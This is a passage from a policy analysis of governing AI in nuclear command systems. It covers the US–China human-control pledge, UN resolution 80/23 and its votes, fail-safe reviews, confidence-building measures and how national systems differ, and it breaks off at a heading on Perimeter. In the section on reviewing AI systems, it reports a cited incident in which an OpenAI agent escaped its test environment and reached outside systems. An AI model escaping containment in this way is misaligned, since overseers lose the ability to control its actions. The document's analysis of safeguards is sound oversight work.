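"The decision to use nuclear weapons" could mean the first decision in a war or every decision to fire. McGuire means the first. Once nuclear weapons have been launched, he expects leaders to delegate, and he thinks AI might then make many decisions, potentially including some on further nuclear use. In Vaddi's example, a President approves "option 1A", a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region carry it out without anyone approving the individual strikes. No US nuclear delivery system works this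 way today, but Vaddi can imagine officials seeing benefits in it 30 years from now. On the looser reading, the President's approval would count as the human decision for the whole attack. The rule is therefore hard to reinterpret for the decision to start a nuclear war, but much easier to reinterpret for later ones.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act instead lists safeguards that AI should not compromise. Vaddi interprets its reference to positive human actions in carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons as covering not only the President but any commander with delegated authority, so a theatre commander would also have to act before a weapon is used. He thinks this goes further than the Nuclear Posture Review, the three-power statement and the sentence shared with China. According to Vaddi, Congress also encouraged the use of AI for decision support, such as combining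 sensor and intelligence data, and directed the Pentagon to ensure that AI adds no risk to strategic forces. This directive closely resembles Saltini and Pan's general goal, so American legislation already combines a fixed human role with a required result. However, the legislation binds only the United States, and a later Congress can change it.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The broadest of these texts, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), comes from states without nuclear weapons. It is usually known as resolution 80/23 and has four operative paragraphs.

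Paragraph 1 "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the weapons are eliminated. It applies to all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it also covers systems without AI. Paragraph 2, which is softer and more detailed, urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies that affirm and implement human control over systems with AI. Those policies should also make clear that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", which is close to the US–China rule. States would report on their measures voluntarily and only as far as national security allows.

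Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums and treaty meetings. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in 2026, so the sponsors could return to it without winning a new debate.

Paragraph 2 asks "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their policies. In the non-proliferation treaty, that term means only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. If it has the same meaning in paragraph 2, the request does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Paragraph 1 names no particular states and would cover all nine nuclear-armed countries.

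The sponsors explain in the resolution's preamble why it covers the whole system. They are concerned that AI could distort the information around a decision and shorten the time for a response, particularly during a launch decision. They also list malfunction, intrusion, bias and invented output as inherent limits of the technology. All of these can do damage before a leader decides anything, so a President could order a launch because a model wrongly confirmed an attack and still comply fully with the US–China sentence.

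Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy and research group, made a related argument in a July 2026 speech, published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them. He quoted the 2021 commission's description of how militaries find and strike targets, in which data generally pass through a series of people between the sensor and the weapon. The commission expected AI to automate some of these stages. A rule that covers only the final decision would allow AI to replace everyone in the series except the last person. Kimball also quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission of analysing large streams of data, which is consistent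 with the pledge to China.

States without nuclear weapons think secrecy makes this worse. According to the Observer Research Foundation, they argue that nobody can readily verify how far AI has entered these systems, which adds to mistrust between the nuclear-armed states. They also see problems for the assurances that protect non-nuclear states. The sponsors want governments to publish their policies, so that other countries would at least know what each government claims to be doing.

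McGuire's objection to "no AI in NC3" does not apply to the resolution, which permits AI anywhere in the system as long as people control and oversee it. The resolution's greater weakness is that "oversight" is vague, so when the sponsors widened the rule, they lost some of the clarity that made the narrow version attractive. Human control has a fairly clear meaning for a launch order, but for a filter that processes thousands of radar returns a second, it could mean that an officer reviews each alert, that an engineer tests the software once a year, or that someone can switch it off. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, lists the definition of human control and the standard for oversight among the questions that states have yet to answer.

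### Who voted how, and why

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although four of them had made the pledges that its preamble cites with approval.

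In its summary of the states' explanations, RSIS gives three main objections:

- France, the United Kingdom and the United States could not support a text that left out the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. China's reasons for abstaining were similar.
- Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
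- Pakistan found the text too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. It added that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and in what they disclose about them.

The Western complaint is accurate, in that the only benefits of AI the preamble mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But a sentence on more accurate warning would have been easy to add, and its absence probably doesn't fully explain three votes against. The three governments had already promised human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision, which covers nearly the whole system. RSIS suspects that nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about their conduct. The Observer Research Foundation similarly thinks they wanted to avoid future commitments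 that might constrain them.

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could dislike Resolution 80/23 and still fully intend to keep a person in charge of launches. When a government announces its own policy, it chooses the terms, decides what counts as critical and can revise the text later. The resolution "demands" the same conduct on behalf of other states, calls for published proof and puts the subject back on the agenda. It also opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use.

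Another vote that day helps separate the possible motives. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea also opposed that resolution, but France, the United Kingdom and China neither opposed it nor abstained. Their objection was therefore to the nuclear text, not to the UN discussing military AI. The United States seems to have objected to the forum itself. It had supported a similar general resolution in 2024, and Klare quotes its explanation for changing sides. It said the new resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. That concern would apply at least as strongly to a demand about US nuclear command.

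The Assembly also voted on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright for its parties, with 119 states in favor and 45 against. Almost the same number of states supported the AI text, but far fewer opposed it. Many states that reject the ban treaty, including some US allies, probably abstained on the AI text because they did not want to vote against human control.

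None of the objections that RSIS reports is to having a person decide on a launch. That is useful evidence for the narrow rule, but it has limits. The preamble cites declarations by the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia, and it urges others to make similar ones. India told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential in military uses of AI, which is broader and vaguer than a promise about nuclear launch. The "assent from rivals" that advocates cite consists mainly of one sentence agreed by Washington and Beijing.

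### The record in 2026

A sentence on human control in a final document of the non-proliferation treaty would have carried more weight than resolution 80/23, because the five nuclear-weapon states are all parties and the document needs consensus. The treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put forward the eight-page draft because he saw no consensus, and that wording about Iran was an important reason. A later article in the same magazine, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. The dispute over Iran shows the risk of placing a promise on human control in a package that an unrelated dispute can block,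 though it is little evidence of whether the five could agree on the promise itself.

The United States and China meanwhile returned to AI directly. It was among the topics of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue on "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Russian state agency Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

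After President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced on 20 November that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the understanding would implicitly cover it, along with much conventional warfare that the 2024 sentence left out.

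The new understanding is weaker than the 2024 sentence in other respects. Bessent spoke of people being "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which lets the machine decide while a person takes some part, whereas the 2024 sentence put the decision under human control. The evidence for the new understanding is also thinner, because it comes from one side's account on television. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The 2024 sentence appeared in two matching official readouts, which are a modest form of commitment, but other governments can quote them, as the General Assembly did.

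It is less clear whether the dialogue has dealt with nuclear command. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC of a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but he listed AI as a separate subject. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration includes Russia, but this principle concerns the decision to go to war and sets no condition on how a command system works.

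States without nuclear weapons continued to press for the wider rule. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that participants at a forum before the ban treaty's first review conference heard that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, was among those who spoke there about AI in nuclear weapons systems. On 4 December the treaty's parties, now 75 states, warned of AI in nuclear "command, control, communication and early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried. By naming early warning, they settled whether sensors belong to command, control and communications, which resolution 80/23 leaves to interpretation. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted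 the conference, so the declaration increases the number of governments asking for the rule without binding any more of them to it.

### Banning particular uses

A state could also promise to keep AI out of specific tasks. Such a promise would cover more than a rule about one decision but less than a rule about the whole system, and no one would have to define oversight for every piece of software.

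McGuire would probably be comfortable, now and for the foreseeable future, with a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems. He reasons that these systems might add only marginally to what intercontinental missiles and crewed systems already provide, so the value of the norm could outweigh the military loss. He mentions Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, which has worried American officials partly because of the risk of accidental use. The ban would apply even when a leader had ordered the attack, so it would restrict the "option 1A" case, which the US–China sentence may allow.

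It is hard to define where full autonomy begins. McGuire admits that the wider debate on autonomous weapons is murky, and the United States has opposed a general ban on them. Once launched, a ballistic missile flies to its target without further human decisions, and nobody proposes to prohibit it for that reason. A workable text would probably have to prohibit weapons from choosing their own target or time of attack. Austin Long's warning about software that reassigns missiles during an attack suggests a similar ban on that function in planning systems.

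McGuire has looked for lines beyond these and found no clear ones. The Pentagon expects large advantages from automation and is reluctant to rule out more of it. He instead recommends making systems secure and reliable and encouraging other countries to adopt similar standards, because an accident-prone system anywhere endangers the United States. Saltini and Pan also start from the idea that each state has an interest in the safety of other states' systems, but they and McGuire disagree about whether that shared interest can be expressed as a number.

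Some dangerous uses of AI lie outside nuclear command. AI might help to find ballistic missile submarines by picking faint signals out of satellite and undersea data, and a state that feared for its submarines might feel pressure to use its weapons early. Vaddi can imagine governments agreeing, in calmer times, to leave each other's submarines alone, but he doubts that Washington would give up the capability, because US strategy includes attacking an enemy's nuclear forces in a war. States would have to give up far more under such a ban than under the one on machine launch decisions. The submarine example also supports Pakistan's complaint that a text about command systems misses part of the problem.

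Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could rely on machine recommendations unless states define which decisions humans must make. He also said the field lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Negotiators need such scenarios to choose which uses to ban. Without them, negotiators will tend to ban the uses that are easiest to describe, such as automating the launch decision, which few governments want to do.

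### Whether the pledges are technology-neutral

Saltini and Pan's criticism that human-in-the-loop rules are not technology-neutral applies to some of these texts much more than others. The two leaders agreed on the US–China sentence while discussing military AI, but it names no technology and would forbid a launch decision by a neural network, a conventional program or a mechanical timer. Paragraph 1 of resolution 80/23 is also neutral, but paragraph 2 covers only systems that integrate AI, a term the resolution does not define. Under RSIS's definition, which covers only systems trained on large datasets, paragraph 2 would miss older automation such as the Soviet Perimetr system. Bessent's version depends on "superintelligence", a word with no settled technical meaning.

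Even the technology-neutral texts are prescriptive. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, questioned whether people should keep a fixed role. He would already choose a robotaxi over an average human driver, and he expects that within five or ten years AI will do much intelligence and targeting work better than a tired 25-year-old. If he is right, a rule that requires people at every stage could eventually keep a less safe system in place, while a safety goal would allow a state to switch.

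How strong this objection is depends on whether the task can be tested. If software clearly classifies missiles better than people do, requiring an officer to approve each classification might add delay and errors. No comparable test could show that a machine makes better decisions about retaliation. Vaddi's argument about political responsibility therefore justifies a fixed rule on human control of the launch decision, but it gives much less support for such rules throughout the warning system. Evidence on how people perform under pressure matters in both cases.

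The wide texts are therefore most exposed to Saltini and Pan's criticism, though they also address more of the danger. One way to reduce this conflict would be to keep the launch rule fixed and let the human role elsewhere vary with the task, as long as each government explains that role. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Someone would then have to check whether a country's safeguards work, and for now only that country's own government has the access to do so.

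## The case for national reviews and confidence-building measures

Only a government can examine its own nuclear command system in depth, so several organisations want every nuclear-armed state to start by doing that, without waiting for a common rule or number. Their main proposal is the fail-safe review, a periodic independent national review of a state's protection against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. They also propose confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between states, such as notifications or exchanges of doctrine.

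One argument for starting with national reviews is that nobody yet knows what a common rule should restrict. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a 2023 study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues found that uncertainty about AI's benefits and risks makes governments less likely to negotiate. They also thought it unclear whether an agreement should regulate the technology or how states use it.

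Herbert Lin objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody could verify limits on AI. Satellites could detect a rival building submarines and missile silos, but they cannot see software. An inspector would have to read the code a computer was actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that states should not rely on mutual agreements to give up AI in their nuclear forces, and can better manage the risks of their own AI through self-restraint. He develops this argument mainly for AI that threatens another country's weapons, for example by finding its submarines, where each side would have to give up a real advantage. The argument has less force against a promise to keep a person in charge of launches, because a government loses little if it keeps this promise while its rival cheats.

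A review also avoids exposing a state's weak points to its rivals, because the state can keep the findings private. British officials and outside experts at a London meeting in October 2024 discussed the point that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification, according to the European Leadership Network's summary (2025).

### How a fail-safe review works

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, where it describes a device whose failure does no serious harm. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces one of its first nuclear uses to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The memorandum described a procedure in which bombers could take off on alert but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction, so a broken radio would stop an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists other safeguards, including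 coded locks on weapons, physical switches that prevent detonation and the rule that no one can launch or detonate a weapon alone. A review checks whether such safeguards still work and whether new threats can bypass them.

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and Congress ordered both. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led the first in 1990–92. Her independent commission recommended more than 50 steps, according to Oxford Analytica's *US nuclear 'fail-safe' thinking may interest Russia*. Berghofer finds evidence that at least one of these recommendations led the Navy to add coded control devices to its submarine-launched Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

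Kirkpatrick's commission had to assess both protection against unauthorised use and the timely, reliable execution of a genuine order. This broader scope is an advantage over a numerical limit on accidents, which covers only the first. Reviewers with access to the whole system can ask whether a new lock would delay an authorised launch and, if so, recommend a different safeguard.

The second review began as a proposal by Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chairs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. The European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* dates his proposal to March 2020. In December 2021 Congress passed a law that required the defence secretary to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear forces. According to an NTI fact sheet, the review included the systems that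 detect and assess an attack, and aimed partly to prevent nuclear use after a false warning. The reviewers finished in 2024.

Berghofer calls the reviewers "semi-independent". They had access to classified information but did not belong to the organisations that run the nuclear forces. According to an article on Vandenbroeck's website, a weak source for such a claim, two non-profit research organisations, the RAND Corporation and MITRE, led the review under the Pentagon's direction. If this is right, the reviewers answered to the department whose systems they were judging.

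Very little of this work is public. Congress heard the results of the first review in a classified briefing, although the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* now lists the committee's final report among its documents. In October 2025, Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed on the second review, whereas NTI states that it had. NTI is probably better informed, because it worked with Congress to obtain the review. Berghofer also found that the Trump administration had said nothing in public about the review or about its plans for acting on the findings. Fail-safe reviews are advisory, and a government can ignore their advice without outsiders finding out.

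### Reviewing systems that contain AI

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes a new generation of "AI-informed" reviews. She shares Shanahan's concern about systems outside formal nuclear command, and wants a better understanding of where governments use AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. She also says that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand the models.

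Williams names three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold:

- Systems behave largely as their designers intended.
- Human judgement remains central to decisions.
- Engineers can adequately test and validate the technology.

The first matters because a conventional safeguard protects against failures that someone has foreseen. Nikita Gryazin, a commentator for the European Leadership Network, cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached outside systems. He argues that the breach shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that states need layered barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use. He accepts that it does not show that a language model could enter a nuclear command system.

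The second assumption affects even the long-standing two-person rule. If both officers rely on the same AI-generated assessment, the rule still prevents either of them from acting alone, but their judgements are no longer independent. A reviewer who checked only whether two people were present would miss this change.

The doubt about testing is the most awkward for the proposal, because an independent panel can't certify a model that nobody can adequately test. Shanahan regards exercises and wargames as crucial but insufficient for nuclear command, and thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle. Even if a review couldn't show that a system is safe, it could usefully establish where a government uses AI, who can override it and what would happen if it failed. Where reviewers couldn't test a use, they could recommend leaving AI out.

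The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes how some of this testing could work in the United States. Testers would measure how often a model produces false output under many realistic conditions, which could require highly sensitive military data. They would then check whether operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure questioned the model's answers. Finally, they would simulate a range of known attacks on the model and its users. The proposal applies these tests to AI in the upkeep of warheads as well as in command systems, with stricter oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation.

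Under this plan, five defence and energy bodies would write the framework. They include US Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then run the assessments. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements and trade-offs in the nuclear programme, so that people with AI expertise would be present for its decisions.

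The framework is therefore an internal process, in which Strategic Command would help write the tests and then apply them to systems it operates. Fail-safe reviews are more independent but rare. The two American ones were more than 30 years apart. The framework and the reviews would work better together. Internal testers could examine each new model before the military adopted it, while outsiders periodically checked whether the tests were good and whether commanders had acted on the results.

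### Weighing each use separately

Both kinds of review need some way of deciding which uses of AI deserve the most attention. Lin offers six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Companies are already pursuing something similar.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against a clear correct answer.
- The rest of the system can still work without the AI.
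- An independent mechanism can limit the damage from a failure.

Predicting when a part will need replacing does well on this list, but recommending a course of action in a crisis does badly because the stakes are high and there is no correct answer to compare the recommendation with. Lin considers AI safer for choosing targets in advance, when planners can examine each suggestion, than for choosing them in real time.

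He regards the six conditions as incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them all, so policymakers should look at how many of them a use satisfies. The more it satisfies, the more sensible it probably is. This is a reason not to summarise the risk in a single probability, but a simple count can also mislead. Software that classifies objects in early warning, for example, satisfies four of the six conditions. Engineers can test it against known launches, civilian image recognition provides a rough commercial parallel, the older processing can keep running beside it, and an independent radar can catch some of its errors. It fails the other two, low stakes and time for review, which are probably the most important when missiles may be half an hour away. Reviewers would do better to treat some conditions as essential than to count them all equally.

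Lin also insists that AI must be judged together with a country's nuclear posture. A false alarm is more dangerous for a state that may launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive, and would be less dangerous if that state had no vulnerable missiles in silos. A national review can therefore consider changing the missiles as well as the software. It can also recommend more AI, for example in vetting the people who work with nuclear weapons. The United States vets them continuously, and Lin thinks AI could flag worrying information for a human to examine or help confirm the identity of someone seeking access. A rule that kept AI out would prevent these uses.

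### What the IST study tested and proposed

IST instead asked what states could do for one another. The US State Department's arms-control bureau sponsored the work. Wehsener and colleagues reviewed the literature, held roundtables and workshops, and ran a tabletop exercise with government officials and AI researchers. The players acted as national security advisers in a crisis between four fictional countries. They first considered whether to add AI to their nuclear systems, then how to respond when an adversary did so. Later rounds introduced the fusion of several data streams, then a decision-support program, an attack on that program and finally targeting tools.

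The players trusted human advice more than machine advice, the opposite of the automation bias described as a risk in much of the literature. The study does not measure the size of the gap, and officers who have used a machine for years may well treat it differently from people playing an unfamiliar game in peacetime. Some players also kept the AI systems on during the crisis to collect better data on their reliability, although they were not comfortable using the results.

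AI researchers in the exercise questioned whether the fictional systems were realistic, while policy specialists distrusted the systems but could not judge their realism. The word "explainability" also caused confusion, because researchers used it for technical methods of interpreting a model, while officials often meant an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its answer. Wehsener and colleagues believe the exercise would have gone very differently without the researchers. The exercise supports Williams's worry about expertise and suggests that a fail-safe panel of only retired officers and officials might not know what to ask.

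IST used these discussions to draw up 12 confidence-building measures in four groups. It placed versions of each measure on a scale from less effort and less international collaboration to more of both, without giving them numerical scores. The table gives one example from each end of the scale for each group.

| Group | What the measures cover | Less effort and collaboration | More effort and collaboration |
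|---|---|---|---|
| Use or non-use of AI | AI in NC3 and delivery systems; deployment in contested areas | An official states that the US would not build an AI "dead hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign a multilateral agreement |
| Trust, safety and responsible use | Testing standards; responsible use; the human role; protection against corrupted data | An official announces binding US testing standards for nuclear weapon systems | Several countries agree testing standards and accept inspections |
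| Communication and crisis response | Hotlines; emergency teams; attribution of cyberattacks on AI | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an incident | The US, Russian and Chinese leaders speak on a shared hotline |
| Collaboration, education and transparency | Contacts between companies; training for officials; exchanges of doctrine | A department arranges briefings by AI experts | Countries exchange shared definitions of AI uses and threats |

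The scale measures difficulty, so a government cannot use it to find the step that would reduce the risk most. A message between ambassadors might prevent a war even though it is easy to send, and years of work on a shared definition might prevent nothing. The study also included few Chinese or Russian views, which its authors regretted, and a step rated as low effort in Washington may be difficult in Beijing.

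The most demanding versions of these measures, such as a multilateral requirement for human control in certain NC3 systems and testing standards backed by inspections, amount to common rules. IST's participants also warned that unclear red lines on AI in NC3 could be highly destabilising, which is a reason not to leave everything to national discretion.

### What a rival learns from a private review

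A secret review gives a rival no reason to feel safer. The rival does not know what problems the reviewers found, whether the government fixed them, or whether the panel was free to criticise. It may suspect that the review's real purpose was to make the nuclear forces faster and more reliable in war, since that was openly half of the Kirkpatrick commission's task.

A review can make a rival safer without reassuring it. If reviewers find a fault that could have caused a mistaken launch and engineers repair it, the countries within range benefit even if they never hear about the repair. That benefit alone justifies the review. But a repair they never hear about won't reassure a government that keeps its own missiles ready for immediate launch because it distrusts the other side's computers.

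Advocates want governments to publish their methods. Berghofer's model is France. Its defence code describes how the state separates the chain that secures its nuclear weapons from the chain that carries out orders, and the government reports to parliament on these controls. French officials consider the arrangement specific to their arsenal and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe". Britain has no comparable single document, and Berghofer wants its government to say more about the secretive group that appears to audit the vulnerabilities of the British deterrent.

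The French example also shows that publication may prove little. As Wehsener and colleagues point out, French law allows documents on nuclear weapons to stay classified indefinitely, so outsiders cannot establish the details of the French command system. A rival can learn who is responsible for the safeguards but not how well they work.

Parallel reviews would offer somewhat more. If two rivals announced that they were each putting the same questions to an independent panel, each would know that the other's officials had to consider, for instance, what happens when a warning model receives false data. They could compare methods without sharing results. In a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific*, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery argues that reviews could serve as a confidence-building measure in this way, by increasing transparency as well as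 resilience. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes further and calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. An audit will reassure a rival only if the rival trusts the auditor, and governments are unlikely to give classified access to anyone their rivals would choose.

No nuclear-armed state other than the United States has publicly adopted the practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing* reports workshops with officials and experts from China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. In February 2026, 75 senior figures endorsed the idea. Berghofer admits that Russia and China might not reciprocate if the Western powers disclosed more. Interest at a workshop also does not mean that a government would let a panel of outsiders into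 its nuclear command facilities.

### From separate reviews to a shared commitment

The Rome Declaration calls for both national fail-safe reviews and a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and launch systems". More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, adopted it on 16 July 2026 at an assembly in Rome on AI and nuclear war.

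Gryazin takes the treaty seriously in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026) but expects it to be slow. He would begin with national reviews and crisis procedures between pairs of states. Confidence-building measures could run alongside negotiations and build habits that a treaty could later rely on. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and notify each other of major military activities. An equivalent for AI could start with voluntary exchanges of national principles on human control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and procedures for reporting AI incidents.

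Many of his measures are meant to give leaders more time. Keeping missiles at lower readiness delays a launch, and a hotline lets leaders ask what an ambiguous signal means. Neither requires inspecting software, and both help whether a false warning comes from a neural network or a faulty chip.

Reviews could also help negotiators define "reckless." The treaty the Declaration proposes would need to distinguish reckless uses from acceptable ones, and nobody yet has the evidence to do so. If several national panels independently concluded that a certain use was too dangerous, their governments could jointly ban it without publishing the faults behind that conclusion. Reviews could also supply test results and failure records for setting a numerical goal later, provided the panels recorded them in comparable ways.

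States could make a shared commitment to review all their nuclear systems at fixed intervals, using people who do not run those systems, and to announce when each review is finished. The commitment would apply to systems with or without AI, and it would not prescribe the design of safeguards or a level of safety. Its wording would determine what the reviews cover. Congress asked for a review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, which covers any technology. The Rome Declaration calls for reviews to reduce vulnerability to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". Read literally, that covers an attack by an AI system but not an error by a state's own warning software, although Gryazin interprets it more broadly.

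Such a promise would be modest, since a government could keep it by commissioning a weak panel and ignoring the report. It would be more useful if the states also agreed on a minimum list of questions. Gryazin suggests asking whether anyone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clearly assigned, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. A government could keep its answers secret and still tell the other states that it had asked the questions.

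## Whether one commitment can fit different national systems

Each national review can suit the system it examines, but a shared rule or safety goal has to apply to systems that work in different ways. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues point out that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, which is narrower than the American definition. A promise about "AI in NC3" could therefore cover less of the Chinese system than of the American one, even if both governments signed the same text.

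Su and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same basic features in every nuclear-armed state's system, including an affirmative decision to use the weapons, high-level deliberation, and information from both people and computers. A common text could refer to any of these features, but states differ in who makes the decision, how early, and on what evidence.

### How the national systems differ

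The US President, who alone can order a launch, may do so before enemy warheads arrive. Outside analysts usually call this option "launch on warning". The defence and state departments prefer "launch under attack", because several independent sensors would first have to indicate an attack. Su and colleagues consider the official term misleading, since the missiles would leave before any warhead had exploded. The President can also ride out an attack and respond later, as Vaddi mentioned in the ChinaTalk interview.

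Analysts apply the same two terms to Russia. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, refers to the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches, so warning information matters to a Russian decision on nuclear use. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, writes that Russian doctrine also treats an attack on the command system itself as possible grounds for nuclear use. Neither text shows how long Russian leaders would wait for a warning to be confirmed.

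China is building up its early warning systems and, according to Su and colleagues, is thought to be fielding satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and other radars that can detect stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. It is less clear how China intends to use them. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and outside experts have long assumed that it stores warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. The US government believes China may be moving to launch on warning and cites its many new missile silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese missile force, has said that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons land. But Yang no longer speaks for the force, and the silos could simply be meant to help missiles survive an attack. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these warning systems.

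Britain always keeps at least one ballistic missile submarine on patrol. France has both submarines and aircraft, and says it keeps only the forces it needs to deter threats to its vital interests. A government has less reason to hurry if an enemy cannot find its submarine. Saltini infers that both countries would probably use AI for decision support and secure communication, and that Britain would also use it for early warning. She also lists measures that would make French forces resilient, including the ability to keep operating without AI in an extreme situation.

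Distances in South Asia are so short that a country may have almost no warning of an attack. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in stressing the danger, but the flight times are certainly far shorter than the half hour a missile takes from Russia to the United States. Su and colleagues argue that this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

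India has published the outline of its command structure, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises it. Like China, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Some analysts nevertheless think it is acquiring the means to launch on warning, because it now keeps Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allows it to fit the warheads in advance. This makes the missiles quicker to fire, but it doesn't show that India intends to launch before an attack lands.

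### What Perimeter automates

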